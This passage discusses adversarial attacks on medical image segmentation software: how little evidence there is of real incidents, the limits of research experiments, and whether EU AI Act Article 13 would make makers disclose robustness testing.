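In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that sophisticated adversarial attacks had yet to appear in health care. They were describing health care in general, not segmentation products. A lack of reported cases would be weak evidence that none had occurred, because the scan would look normal and a hospital that noticed a wrong outline would probably attribute it to an ordinary model error. Without a stored hash or signature, investigators would have little to compare the scan with.

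The experiments used research models, so they don't show how commercial segmentation software would perform under attack. Mirsky and colleagues used a real scanner and network in their hospital test, but they scanned a dummy and did not attack a segmentation product. The screening model they fooled came from a competition. It is also unclear whether makers of commercial segmentation software test for such attacks and report the results.

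The EU AI Act may give hospitals some of this information. Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity at which the maker tested it. But a maker could meet that requirement without testing against PGD or VAFA attacks, so a hospital that wanted those results would still have to ask for them.
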